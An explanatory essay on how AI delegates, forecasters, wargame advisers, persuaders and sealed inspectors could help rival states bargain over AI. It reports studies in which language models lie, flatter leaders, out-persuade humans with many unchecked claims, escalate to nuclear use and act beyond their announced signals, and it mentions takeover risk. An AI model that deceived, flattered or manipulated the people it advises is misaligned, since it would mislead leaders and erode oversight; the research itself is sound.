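The mediator could try to reward honesty. A buyer who values the item at v can pretend to value it slightly less and, if a trade follows, gain slightly more than a buyer who really holds that lower value. To keep buyers honest, the mediator must let their expected gain rise with v at a rate equal to their chance of trading. If every beneficial trade goes through, that chance is v, because v is the probability that the seller's value is lower. The buyer must then expect a gain of at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. Sellers need another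 1/6 by the same argument. Keeping both sides honest therefore requires a combined gain of at least 1/3 on average, but the trades produce only 1/6.

The mediator can reduce the bill by refusing trades with small gains. If it requires v to exceed c by at least k, the rewards for honesty fall to (1 − k)³/3, while the gains from trade fall more slowly, to 1/6 − k²/2 + k³/3. As k rises, the two first become equal at k = 1/4, where both are 9/64, or about 84 per cent of the possible 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other rule does better.

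| Procedure | Beneficial trades completed | Average gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 1/2, which either side may refuse | 50% | 1/8 | 75% |
| Best mediator that cannot check claims | 56% | 9/64 | 84% |
| Mediator that can check both sides' claims | 100% | 1/6 | 100% |

The best possible mediator improves surprisingly little on a fixed price, which needs no mediator. It also misses 44 per cent of the beneficial trades, though these are the ones with the smallest gains.

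A cleverer mediator runs into the same limit. Under any procedure, each party will settle on some way of behaving that depends on its true value. Another mediator could ask each party for that value and then behave that way on its behalf. The results would be the same, and nobody would have a reason to lie. Every procedure therefore has an equivalent in which the parties report honestly, and the calculation above covers all of those. The mediator must sometimes let a good deal go, because if it proposed the deal anyway, both sides would learn that they can shade their reports further.

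Honest delegates don't solve the problem either, because a principal can lie to its own delegate. The delegates also aren't reliably honest. Zhu and colleagues measured lie rates of about 40 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 32 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Agentic markets* points out that agents built on language models don't necessarily play equilibrium strategies, so a real market of such agents could do better or worse than 84 per cent. A government that discovered it could gain by misreporting would have little reason not to do so.

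The limit doesn't apply to a mediator that can check both parties' claims, because it no longer has to give them an incentive to be honest. It can establish both values and set a price between them, so every beneficial trade goes through. Checking only the seller's value also allows every beneficial trade, but the mediator then has to set the price at that value and let the buyer decide. The buyer gets the entire gain, because the buyer's value is still private and a smaller share wouldn't be enough to keep the buyer honest. A seller who expects this has no reason to volunteer for inspection.

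### Bargaining help in a contest over AI

AI delegates and mediators are most useful when a good deal exists but nobody has found it. An agreement on AI might cover chip stocks, limits on training, inspections, export controls and shared safety research. Ten such terms with four options each give more than a million possible packages. Human negotiators can examine very few of these, but AI systems can search widely and consult leaders only on the choices that matter. Forethought expects AI to help most when time is short, many parties are involved or information is hard to exchange openly.

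How much a mediator can do about private information depends on what the parties are hiding. In the example of the two states disputing a prize worth 100, everyone knows that A would win a war with probability 0.6. If each side hides only its costs of war, the mediator can propose giving A 60 and the other state 40. Both sides prefer that split to war whatever their costs are, so the mediator doesn't need to ask about them.

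Hidden strength is harder for the mediator to deal with. Suppose A and B are in a dispute over something worth 100, fighting costs each side 10, and B may have an unannounced AI system that raises its chance of winning from 40 to 70 per cent. A thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the system exists. Fighting is worth 50 to A against a weak B and 20 against a strong one, or 44 on average. A strong B expects 60 from fighting and won't accept less. If the mediator gives more to a B that claims to be strong, a weak B will make the same claim. The mediator would therefore have to give every B at least 60 to rule out war. That leaves A with at most 40, which is less than the 44 it expects from fighting, so A would rather fight.

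This case differs from Myerson and Satterthwaite's in that a mutually acceptable deal always exists and B's secret also changes what A can expect. But the mediator must still let some deals fail to keep B honest. It can deter a weak B from bluffing only by leaving about a third of the claims of strength unsettled. An honest weak B can get up to 50, because A will concede no more to it. Bluffing would then bring 60 two times in three and a war worth 30 the third time, which also averages 50.

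If the mediator can check whether the system exists, it can propose 40 for a weak B and 70 for a strong one, and both states prefer either settlement to war. This works only if the mediator can check without giving the secret away, which is a problem for AI inspectors. A mediator might count chips or test a model, but some secrets leave nothing to inspect, such as how much risk a leader would accept to stay ahead.

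Bundling many issues can make lying harder. If two parties settle a hundred unrelated questions at once, a mediator will notice when one party calls ninety of them vital. But the questions in an AI agreement are related, because a single hidden advantage may change a state's position on all of them.

Better bargaining doesn't solve the commitment problem or the problem of leaders who want to race. Rivals may also distrust the AI agents that do the bargaining. The United States and China would each want to use its own agent, and the side with the weaker one might not be able to tell a fair compromise from a bad bargain. Its safest response would be to have officials recheck every term, which would slow the talks to the officials' pace again.

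## AI in forecasting tournaments

Rivals can fail to reach a deal that would benefit them both because they disagree about the facts, such as which of them would win a race or how much damage the race would do. A forecast that both believed could narrow the disagreement. AI systems could plausibly provide such forecasts because they now compete with expert human forecasters in public tournaments, where anyone can check their record.

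### How forecasts are scored

The most common measure is the Brier score. For each question, take the probability the forecaster gave, subtract it from 1 if the event happened or from 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The Brier score is the average over all questions, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. Suppose Ada and Ben forecast the same three events:

| Question | Outcome | Ada's forecast | Squared error | Ben's forecast | Squared error |
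|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the ceasefire last until June? | Yes | 95% | 0.0025 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Will the central bank raise rates? | No | 5% | 0.0025 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Will the bill pass? | No | 90% | 0.81 | 60% | 0.36 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.27** | | **0.16** |

Both leaned the right way on the first two questions and the wrong way on the third. Ada was closer on the first two, but her confident mistake about the bill outweighed that. She would have done slightly better by answering 50 per cent every time, which always scores 0.25.

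The Brier score, where lower is better, also rewards honesty. If Ben believes that an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, he can expect a score of 0.21 if he says so and 0.30 if he claims to be certain. A forecaster who cares only about the score therefore gains nothing by misstating a belief, whereas a state often gains by slightly misstating its limits to a mediator.

### How AI compares with people

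The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have been exceptionally accurate in earlier tournaments. Half of its questions come from prediction markets, and software generates the rest from data such as share prices and economic statistics.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model at the time, and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute projected that they would match superforecasters in late 2026. In July 2026, it announced that they probably had, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were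 entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi AI's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving and answering new questions. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts, but the institute concedes that the comparison becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

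ForecastBench shows entrants a recent market price with each market question, so a system can do well by copying it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the market, and that none convincingly beat it after correction for the number of tests. On the Brier Index, where 100 is perfect and always answering 50 per cent scores 50, copying the price would score about 70.9. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6, so both seem to add something beyond the price. But the institute's baseline models, which lack the research tools that tournament entrants use, scored 68.1 with the price and only 51.5 without it. This matters because governments will often want forecasts on secret or unusual matters for which no market exists.

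Tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoid some of these problems. They pit a team of the best bots against a team of ten expert forecasters, called Pros. Both teams answer the same questions in the same season, and the bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus compares the probabilities the two teams gave to the outcome that occurred, and a score of zero means they were equally accurate. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means that if the Pros gave the true outcome a 50 per cent chance, the bots gave it about 41 per cent.

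In February, Metaculus (2026) reported projections that AI could surpass the Pros by mid-2027. The bots had scored −20.03 against the Pros in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026 they scored −1.25 over 99 questions, with a margin of error from −4.87 to 2.37. That range is consistent with a small lead for either side, but not with a gap as large as the previous year's. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer round, in which four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot, down from nine in spring.

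An AI also won the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and beat four startups that had together raised more than $15 million. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of those startups, Preseen, calls recent tournament successes more like exhibition results than wins in strict head-to-head competitions.

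The cost may matter as much as the ranking. A forecast from human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while one AI company produces a forecast in ten minutes for a few dollars. If one person can build a winning system this cheaply, rival governments can each have their own.

### How the systems work

Most of these systems are general-purpose language models inside software that guides them through the research. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and filters out stale or irrelevant results. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch whether respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three subagents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it put the chance at 7 per cent.

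The model must then turn its research into a probability. Metaculus instructs its own bots to note how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the answer could be yes or no. It also tells them to give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.

A model may give a different answer each time it runs, so developers often collect several forecasts and combine them. Using the median keeps one odd run from having too much influence. If five runs give 3, 6, 7, 9 and 40 per cent, the median is 7, while the average is 13. Some developers also mix models from different companies, since these are less likely to make the same mistakes. But adding weak forecasters can make the result worse. In the summer Metaculus round, the team of ten strong bots scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

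The combined forecast may still be too confident. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it rates 80 per cent likely happen about 80 per cent of the time. If only 70 per cent of them happen, the developer can lower such forecasts in future. This correction needs a long record of similar questions, which exists for elections and interest rates but not for treaties on AI.

Developers also have to keep the system from seeing the answers. Live tournaments do this by asking about events that have not happened yet. But developers also like to practise on past questions, using snapshots of old data. A model may have seen the outcome of a past question in training, or may find it on a web page with the wrong date. FutureSearch checked a sample of the searches Claude Opus 5 made in such a test and found no search terms that became relevant only later. It could not rule out the subtler advantage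 that a model trained closer to the events has in knowing where to look.

### The questions leaders would ask

Tournament questions have clear answers within months; the Metaculus Cup, for example, covers four months. But a leader deciding whether to limit AI development wants to know what would happen, perhaps years from now, under a policy that nobody has tried. Competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test their long-range forecasts properly.

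Policy questions are usually conditional, meaning they concern how likely an outcome is if a particular action is taken. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* cites a Forecasting Research Institute finding, then about a year old, that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected AI to improve gradually, but thought it was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

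Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose two states are equally likely to have warm or cold relations. When relations are warm, they sign a treaty 80 per cent of the time and the risk of a crisis is 10 per cent. When relations are cold, they sign 20 per cent of the time and the risk is 40 per cent. The treaty itself has no effect on the risk. A perfect forecaster would still give a 16 per cent chance of a crisis if they sign and 34 per cent if they don't, because states that sign are usually on good terms already.

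The remedy is to ask about warm and cold relations separately, and to do the same for any other factor that might affect both the treaty and the crisis. Ten such factors, each with two possible values, produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI. The method helps only with factors that somebody thought to include, and nobody has shown how well it works. The institute is studying it in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

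Another difficulty with rare disasters is that large relative errors barely affect a forecaster's score. If the true risk of a catastrophe is 1 per cent, a forecast of 0.1 per cent is too low by a factor of ten but worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.00008. Roughly 2,000 independent questions of this kind would have to resolve before the difference could be distinguished from chance. Forecasting tools still give probabilities for such events, but a good tournament record is little evidence that those probabilities are accurate. *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* describes a livestream in which Hanania and a Metaculus director asked the company's Autocast tool for the probability of a war between the United States and China.

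Forecasters also have a poor record on AI itself. Astral Codex Ten observes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and cites a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year. These misses may amount to one large error, since AI capabilities tend to improve together, or the usual method of starting from historical rates may work badly in a field that changes this fast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and specialists about equally accurate on 38 short-term questions from a tournament on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

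### One forecast for two rivals

A shared forecast could still help if both rivals are too optimistic. In the earlier example of a prize worth 100, where fighting costs each side 10, A and B could not settle because A thought it had a 60 per cent chance of winning and B thought it had a 70 per cent chance. Any single estimate that both adopted would restore the bargaining range.

The two sides don't have to trust the forecaster completely. Their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 130 per cent, and the costs of fighting are large enough for them to settle if the total falls to 120 per cent. It falls that far if each side gives the shared forecast one-third of the weight and its own estimate two-thirds.

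In this example, a wrong forecast can also produce a deal, but the deal may not last. If A's true chance is 60 per cent and both believe it is 80, B will accept between 10 and 30. Fighting is actually worth 30 to B, so B will regret almost any such deal once it learns the truth.

In an AI race between two governments, the most useful forecast might be of the shared danger rather than of who will win. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) attributes most of the risk of an AI takeover to powerful people who don't want one but underestimate the danger. It estimates that a takeover would be less than half as likely if people held reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about that risk. If both governments came to expect heavier losses from racing, they would accept a wider range of deals.

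Each government may suspect that the other has influenced the AI forecaster, and thousands of accurate forecasts about elections would not show that it is unbiased on the question that matters to them. Forethought suggests that groups with different loyalties could each train their own truth-seeking AI and see whether the answers converge. Rival states could do the same instead of having to agree on one neutral system. Convergence would be evidence against deliberate bias, but much weaker evidence against shared mistakes. Human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress, for example. Forethought also suggests that people are more willing to invest in a new method while they still expect it to support their views. Rivals might therefore do better to choose their forecasting methods before a crisis.

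Secrets are harder to deal with. If B has an unannounced weapon, it can add that fact to its own copy of the forecaster and get a more favourable number than the public one, which gives it good reason to ignore the shared forecast. Asking both sides to submit their secrets would bring back the mediator's problem, because each would submit whatever made it look strong. A shared forecast therefore cannot replace inspection, but it can correct misjudgements of evidence both sides already have, which Fearon suspected were the more common source of disagreement.

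Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome. If a warning of war leads both sides to take precautions and peace holds, a good forecast may look like a false alarm. It is worse if the warning makes war more likely. Suppose both sides arm in response to the forecast, so that the published probability of war becomes the true one. Announcing 50 per cent then gives an expected Brier score of 0.25, while announcing 95 per cent gives about 0.05. A system trained only to minimise its score would do better by forecasting near-certain war, although forecasting near-certain peace would score equally well.

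Even a correct forecast that both sides believe can make war more likely. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100 to each of them, and a war would cost each side 10. Both learn that A's chance of winning a war, now 60 per cent, will fall to 20 per cent next year. Fighting today is worth 50 to A, but next year B will concede no more than 30. Unless B can bind itself to keep offering more, A has a reason to attack now that it would not have if it expected the balance of power to stay the same. Keeping the forecast confidential between the two leaders would not help, because they would decide whether to attack.

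## AI advisers in simulated international crises

An AI adviser could help a leader decide how to act on a good forecast. Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the adviser reasons well about the opponent, whether it recommends restraint, and whether its advice leaves the leader better off. A model can predict a rival accurately and use the prediction to attack, while constant advice to show restraint may leave the leader open to exploitation. Most experiments so far let the model act as the leader, so they are better evidence about reasoning and restraint than about the effect of advice.

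### Early simulations

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each simulation, copies of one language model controlled eight fictional nations that interacted for 14 turns. Each nation could choose from 27 actions, ranging from disarmament and trade talks to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. The team tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, running each model ten times in each of three scenarios: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack.

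All five models escalated early in the game, and none significantly de-escalated over its course. On a scale from −2 for a peaceful action to 60 for a nuclear one, GPT-3.5's average score in the neutral scenario rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear strikes made up about 7 per cent of actions by GPT-4-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. One strike came with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it." The share was at most about 0.2 per cent for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons.

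These models are now of historical interest. The researchers also gave some nations conflicting goals, and no people played the same game for comparison.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked models for recommendations instead. Their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* contains 400 scenarios written by experts. They swapped in different countries to produce 66,473 questions, each with two or three possible responses. Of the seven models tested, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned towards restraint, while Qwen2 72B and the smallest Llama 3.1 model recommended force much more often.

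The advice also depended on which country was asking. When the only choice was between using force and not using it, Qwen2, the small Llama model and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. If leaders in Washington and Beijing took the same crisis to the same model, the American leader might therefore get more aggressive advice. When Gemini could also recommend threatening force, it mostly did that, so an official who drafts a leader's options could influence the advice without changing the model.

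The benchmark has no right answers, so it can measure whether one model is more restrained than another but not whether its advice is better. The questions were in English only, and each model answered them one at a time, without dealing with the consequences of its answers.

### A nuclear crisis between newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games, which lasted 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. It had 30 possible actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and random accidents sometimes made an action more severe than the one the model had chosen.

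At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The table shows how often each model reached or passed each of three levels of escalation.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model picked any of them.

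For anyone choosing an adviser, the most important result is that GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It lost all four open-ended games against other models but won six of eight when time was limited. A government that had tested it only in open-ended crises would have underestimated how often it would use nuclear weapons, and how often it would win, under a deadline.

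The models often predicted each other well. In open-ended games, Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points on a ladder where tactical nuclear use starts at 450 and all-out war is 1,000. The worst errors came when an opponent changed its behaviour. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won. In another, Gemini expected a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had a record of doing less than it threatened, but GPT-5.2 chose large-scale nuclear strikes. A model with a low average error can still be an unreliable adviser if its errors fall on the turns that decide the crisis, and a model that predicts other language models well may not predict human leaders well.

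The rules of the game probably explain some of the escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more severe action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that made concessions therefore tended to lose territory, which makes the absence of concessions less puzzling, though Payne calls it "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". Each deadline also came with its own scenario, so the effect of time pressure is hard to separate from that of the scenario. The sample of 21 games is also too small to give reliable rates.

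There is less evidence on how models compare with people. Payne summarises a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed, and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. Jensen and colleagues cite another wargame study in which AI did not necessarily lead to escalation. Both studies used models that are now old.

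### Whether a leader would be better off

Payne's games suggest that an AI adviser that helps one leader win may harm both sides if both use it. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models, so a government that wanted to win would have chosen it. But when Claude played a copy of itself, one side launched a nuclear campaign on the fifth turn and the game ended on the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without either using nuclear weapons. These were single games in different scenarios, so the comparison is only suggestive. If it holds up, each of two rival governments gains by picking the more aggressive adviser, but both lose if both do.

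In the experiments by Rivera, Jensen, Payne and their respective colleagues, no human leader received advice. A leader might ignore bad recommendations, or use an aggressive model only to play the enemy. A leader might also follow a bad recommendation that no model would have been allowed to carry out alone, which is one of several ways advice can go wrong that a game between models doesn't capture.

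One risk is flattery, because developers often train models on human ratings, and people may rate agreement more highly than criticism. In the earlier example, two rivals can settle only if their estimates of winning total no more than 120 per cent. Suppose their true chances are 60 and 40 per cent, and each leader's adviser exaggerates his chances by 11 points to please him. The estimates are now 71 and 51 per cent, which total 122, so no deal is acceptable to both leaders, even if neither adviser recommends war.

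Overconfidence is harder to spot when the adviser sounds modest. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation and that its analytical approach could make it overconfident, yet on the same turn it threatened a strategic nuclear attack. A leader who read those caveats might have assumed that the recommendation already accounted for them.

Rivera and colleagues worry that conflicts involve so much information that leaders may come to approve an AI's proposals with minimal deliberation, which would effectively leave the decisions to the AI. Their experiment did not test this, since it included no leaders. Payne's results make the concern more troubling, because at least one model became far more aggressive under a deadline, when a leader would have the least time to check its advice.

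### Steering by persuasion

An AI adviser may also talk a leader into a decision. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports how persuasive AI was in experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat on a neutral topic, and how much further AI moved it.

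| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's additional shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions, and during their coaching they could practise against the AI that had beaten them. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

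The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were barely more likely to suspect lying when more claims were false.

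Among participants surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. This decline matters less in a crisis, where a leader may act within hours of the conversation.

The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about policies they would not have to carry out. A head of government has aides who can object, and AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0). But a leader might consult the same adviser every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether the effect grows over repeated conversations. It is also unclear how much more persuasive an adviser would be if it knew its leader well. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes one study that found messages tailored to a person's psychological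 profile significantly more persuasive, and another that found only small effects from personalisation.

A leader's office could limit the adviser to short replies and have staff check each claim before a decision. These measures would help with accuracy, but even the slowed AI was about as persuasive as coached champions. Shorter replies would also leave out useful information. Neither measure would stop whoever controls the model from choosing which positions it argues for, and that power could also help a small group take over a government.

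### What an adviser could add

Persuasiveness is useful when an adviser is correcting a leader's mistake. 80,000 Hours points to wars that countries rushed into and all sides later regretted. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* describes possible automated briefings for high-stakes decisions and tools that warn people about actions they may regret, which could keep leaders from making "catastrophic unforced errors". An adviser could compare a plan with the intelligence behind it and list the assumptions the plan depends on. Human aides sometimes withhold such objections to protect their careers. An AI has no career to protect, but its training could also lead it to withhold them.

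Forethought also warns that people may trust such tools too much, because it is hard to tell whether a tool's answers are accurate, and that early systems may be hard to replace once people rely on them. Leaders who hand over too much of their thinking may lose the ability to notice a bad briefing. As a precaution, leaders can write down their own judgement before they see the AI's.

An adviser could also play the rival's leader and react to a proposal before anyone sends it. This might show that the rival would mistake a defensive move for preparation for an attack. But the model may assume that the rival thinks as it does. In Payne's games, Claude repeatedly and deliberately went further than it had announced, and GPT-5.2 wrongly attributed this to poor self-control. It would be safer to have several different models each explain what the rival might be thinking, and to treat their disagreements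 as a warning.

Governments can test an AI adviser far more heavily than a human one, by having it work through thousands of past crises. But it may already know how the famous ones ended, and history doesn't record what would have happened if the leader had chosen differently. There is also no past case of nuclear use in a crisis between great powers to test it on.

Consistency tests avoid these problems because they don't require a right answer. A government could give the adviser the same crisis with the countries reversed, with and without a deadline, or with the leader first in favour of an attack and then against it. If the adviser's assessment of the enemy's strength changes with the leader's view, the adviser is sycophantic. Passing these tests would not show that leaders make better decisions with the adviser. To find that out, researchers would have to simulate crises with people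 playing the leaders on both sides, give an adviser to neither side, one side or both, and compare the outcomes.

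## An AI inspector that reports findings and keeps secrets

A mediator can complete far more deals if it can check what each side tells it, but rival states seldom let anyone check. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states are reluctant because an inspection thorough enough to show that a state is keeping an agreement may also show an enemy how to defeat that state. An AI inspector is meant to avoid this trade-off. It would read one state's confidential data and tell the other state only what both had agreed to share, and its operators would then erase the inspector.

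### Why states refuse inspectors

Arming, like war, is costly, and governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016. The usual explanation for why states don't agree to spend less is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state could remove the fear by giving its rival enough access to check compliance.

In their model, state B can arm and state A monitors it. A has to detect secret arming often enough that B does better by complying. But A must not learn so much from monitoring that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal.

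Suppose the two states dispute something worth 100. A would get 50 by attacking, and B would get 40 by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. A deal has to give each side at least that much, which leaves 10 to spare. If A learns enough from thorough inspections to raise the value of attacking to 55, a deal that gives A between 55 and 60 still works. If the value rises to 65, the two sides need a total of 105 and no deal is possible. Looser inspections would reveal less to A but might not deter cheating.

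In the model, a deal is always possible if inspections give A no military advantage, however tempted B is to cheat. With good enough monitoring, A would learn of a violation at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed. An inspector that could report whether B was complying and reveal nothing else would therefore remove a major obstacle. However, the model assumes that A learns of a violation before B has made much progress, which might not be true of a sudden breakout in AI.

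Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden the programmes. But that office also protected Saddam, the United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites connected to Saddam's security, yet senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. The pattern of obstruction fits their explanation well, but their conclusion goes further than the evidence, since a government that wanted Saddam gone might have invaded anyway.

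Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They never agreed to limit armies and aircraft, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its military stocks had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

Cold War negotiators found a way round the problem. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The two sides eventually signed a treaty that relied on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

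The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The stakes are therefore high, but we can't infer from this figure how many agreements the trade-off prevented. Other factors also affect whether states agree to arms control. In a later book, summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible.

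Writers disagree about how severe the trade-off would be for AI. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy, the conditions under which verification has worked before. Daley (2026) is less optimistic in *Proving the Negative*. Drawing on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), he contrasts missile silos, which are easy to recognise, with fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Large clusters of AI chips fall between the two, because they are visible but the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Daley's description fits the present industry better, because the companies that build the most capable models also sell them to ordinary customers.

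### How the inspection would work

States could hire a neutral third party to look at everything and report only on compliance. Coe and Vaynman note that this would avoid the trade-off in principle, but that states may suspect the monitor of bias or fear that their enemy has infiltrated it. Human inspectors also remember what they have seen. Forethought proposes giving the job to an AI system, roughly as follows:

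1. The two states agree on the questions, such as whether any training run at a site exceeded a set limit, and on the form of the answers.
2. They agree on the AI model that will act as inspector and on its instructions.
3. The inspected state loads its data into a sealed computing environment.
4. The inspector reads the data, follows up leads, and asks for anything important that seems to be missing.
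5. It answers the agreed questions. It also reports how confident it is that it had proper access and that nobody tried to distort its conclusions.
6. The operators delete the data and the inspector's working memory.

Structured transparency is the general name for arrangements like this, which let one party learn an agreed fact about another without getting the rest of the information. The fourth step distinguishes an AI inspector from a simple sensor. If the inspector finds invoices for 5,000 chips but logs for only 4,000, it can ask about the other 1,000. The request goes only to the inspected state, so it reveals nothing to the rival, but it shows the inspected state what the inspector has noticed.

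*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes the sealed environment in more detail. The model must retain nothing from one inspection to the next. Information may enter and leave only by routes that everyone has approved, and everyone must be able to confirm that the right model is running with the right instructions. The model must also be trustworthy and good enough at the task.

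They imagine an extreme version in which the model is built into a chip. The parties X-ray the chip to compare it with its blueprints and put it in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. The chip's memory is erased when the power goes off, and it can output only a number from 1 to 10. A more practical version uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. The hardware can also sign a statement identifying the program running there.

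One example resembles an arms inspection. A regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data unsafely, and the company wants to protect its trade secrets. They agree on a model and a question. The model then examines the company's systems and can answer only yes or no.

### What cryptographic proof can and cannot do

Cryptographers can already prove a claim without revealing the evidence, using methods called zero-knowledge proofs. Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a physical version for nuclear weapons in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). To confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design, inspectors compare it with a reference warhead that both sides accept as real. A beam of neutrons passes through each object, and detectors behind it count how many get through at each point.

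Those counts would reveal the design, so the host country gives each detector a secret starting count. If a real warhead lets 300 neutrons through at one point and 700 at another, the host starts the first detector at 700 and the second at 300. A real warhead brings both to 1,000, so the inspectors see the same number everywhere. A fake that lets 450 neutrons through at the first point brings that detector to 1,150.
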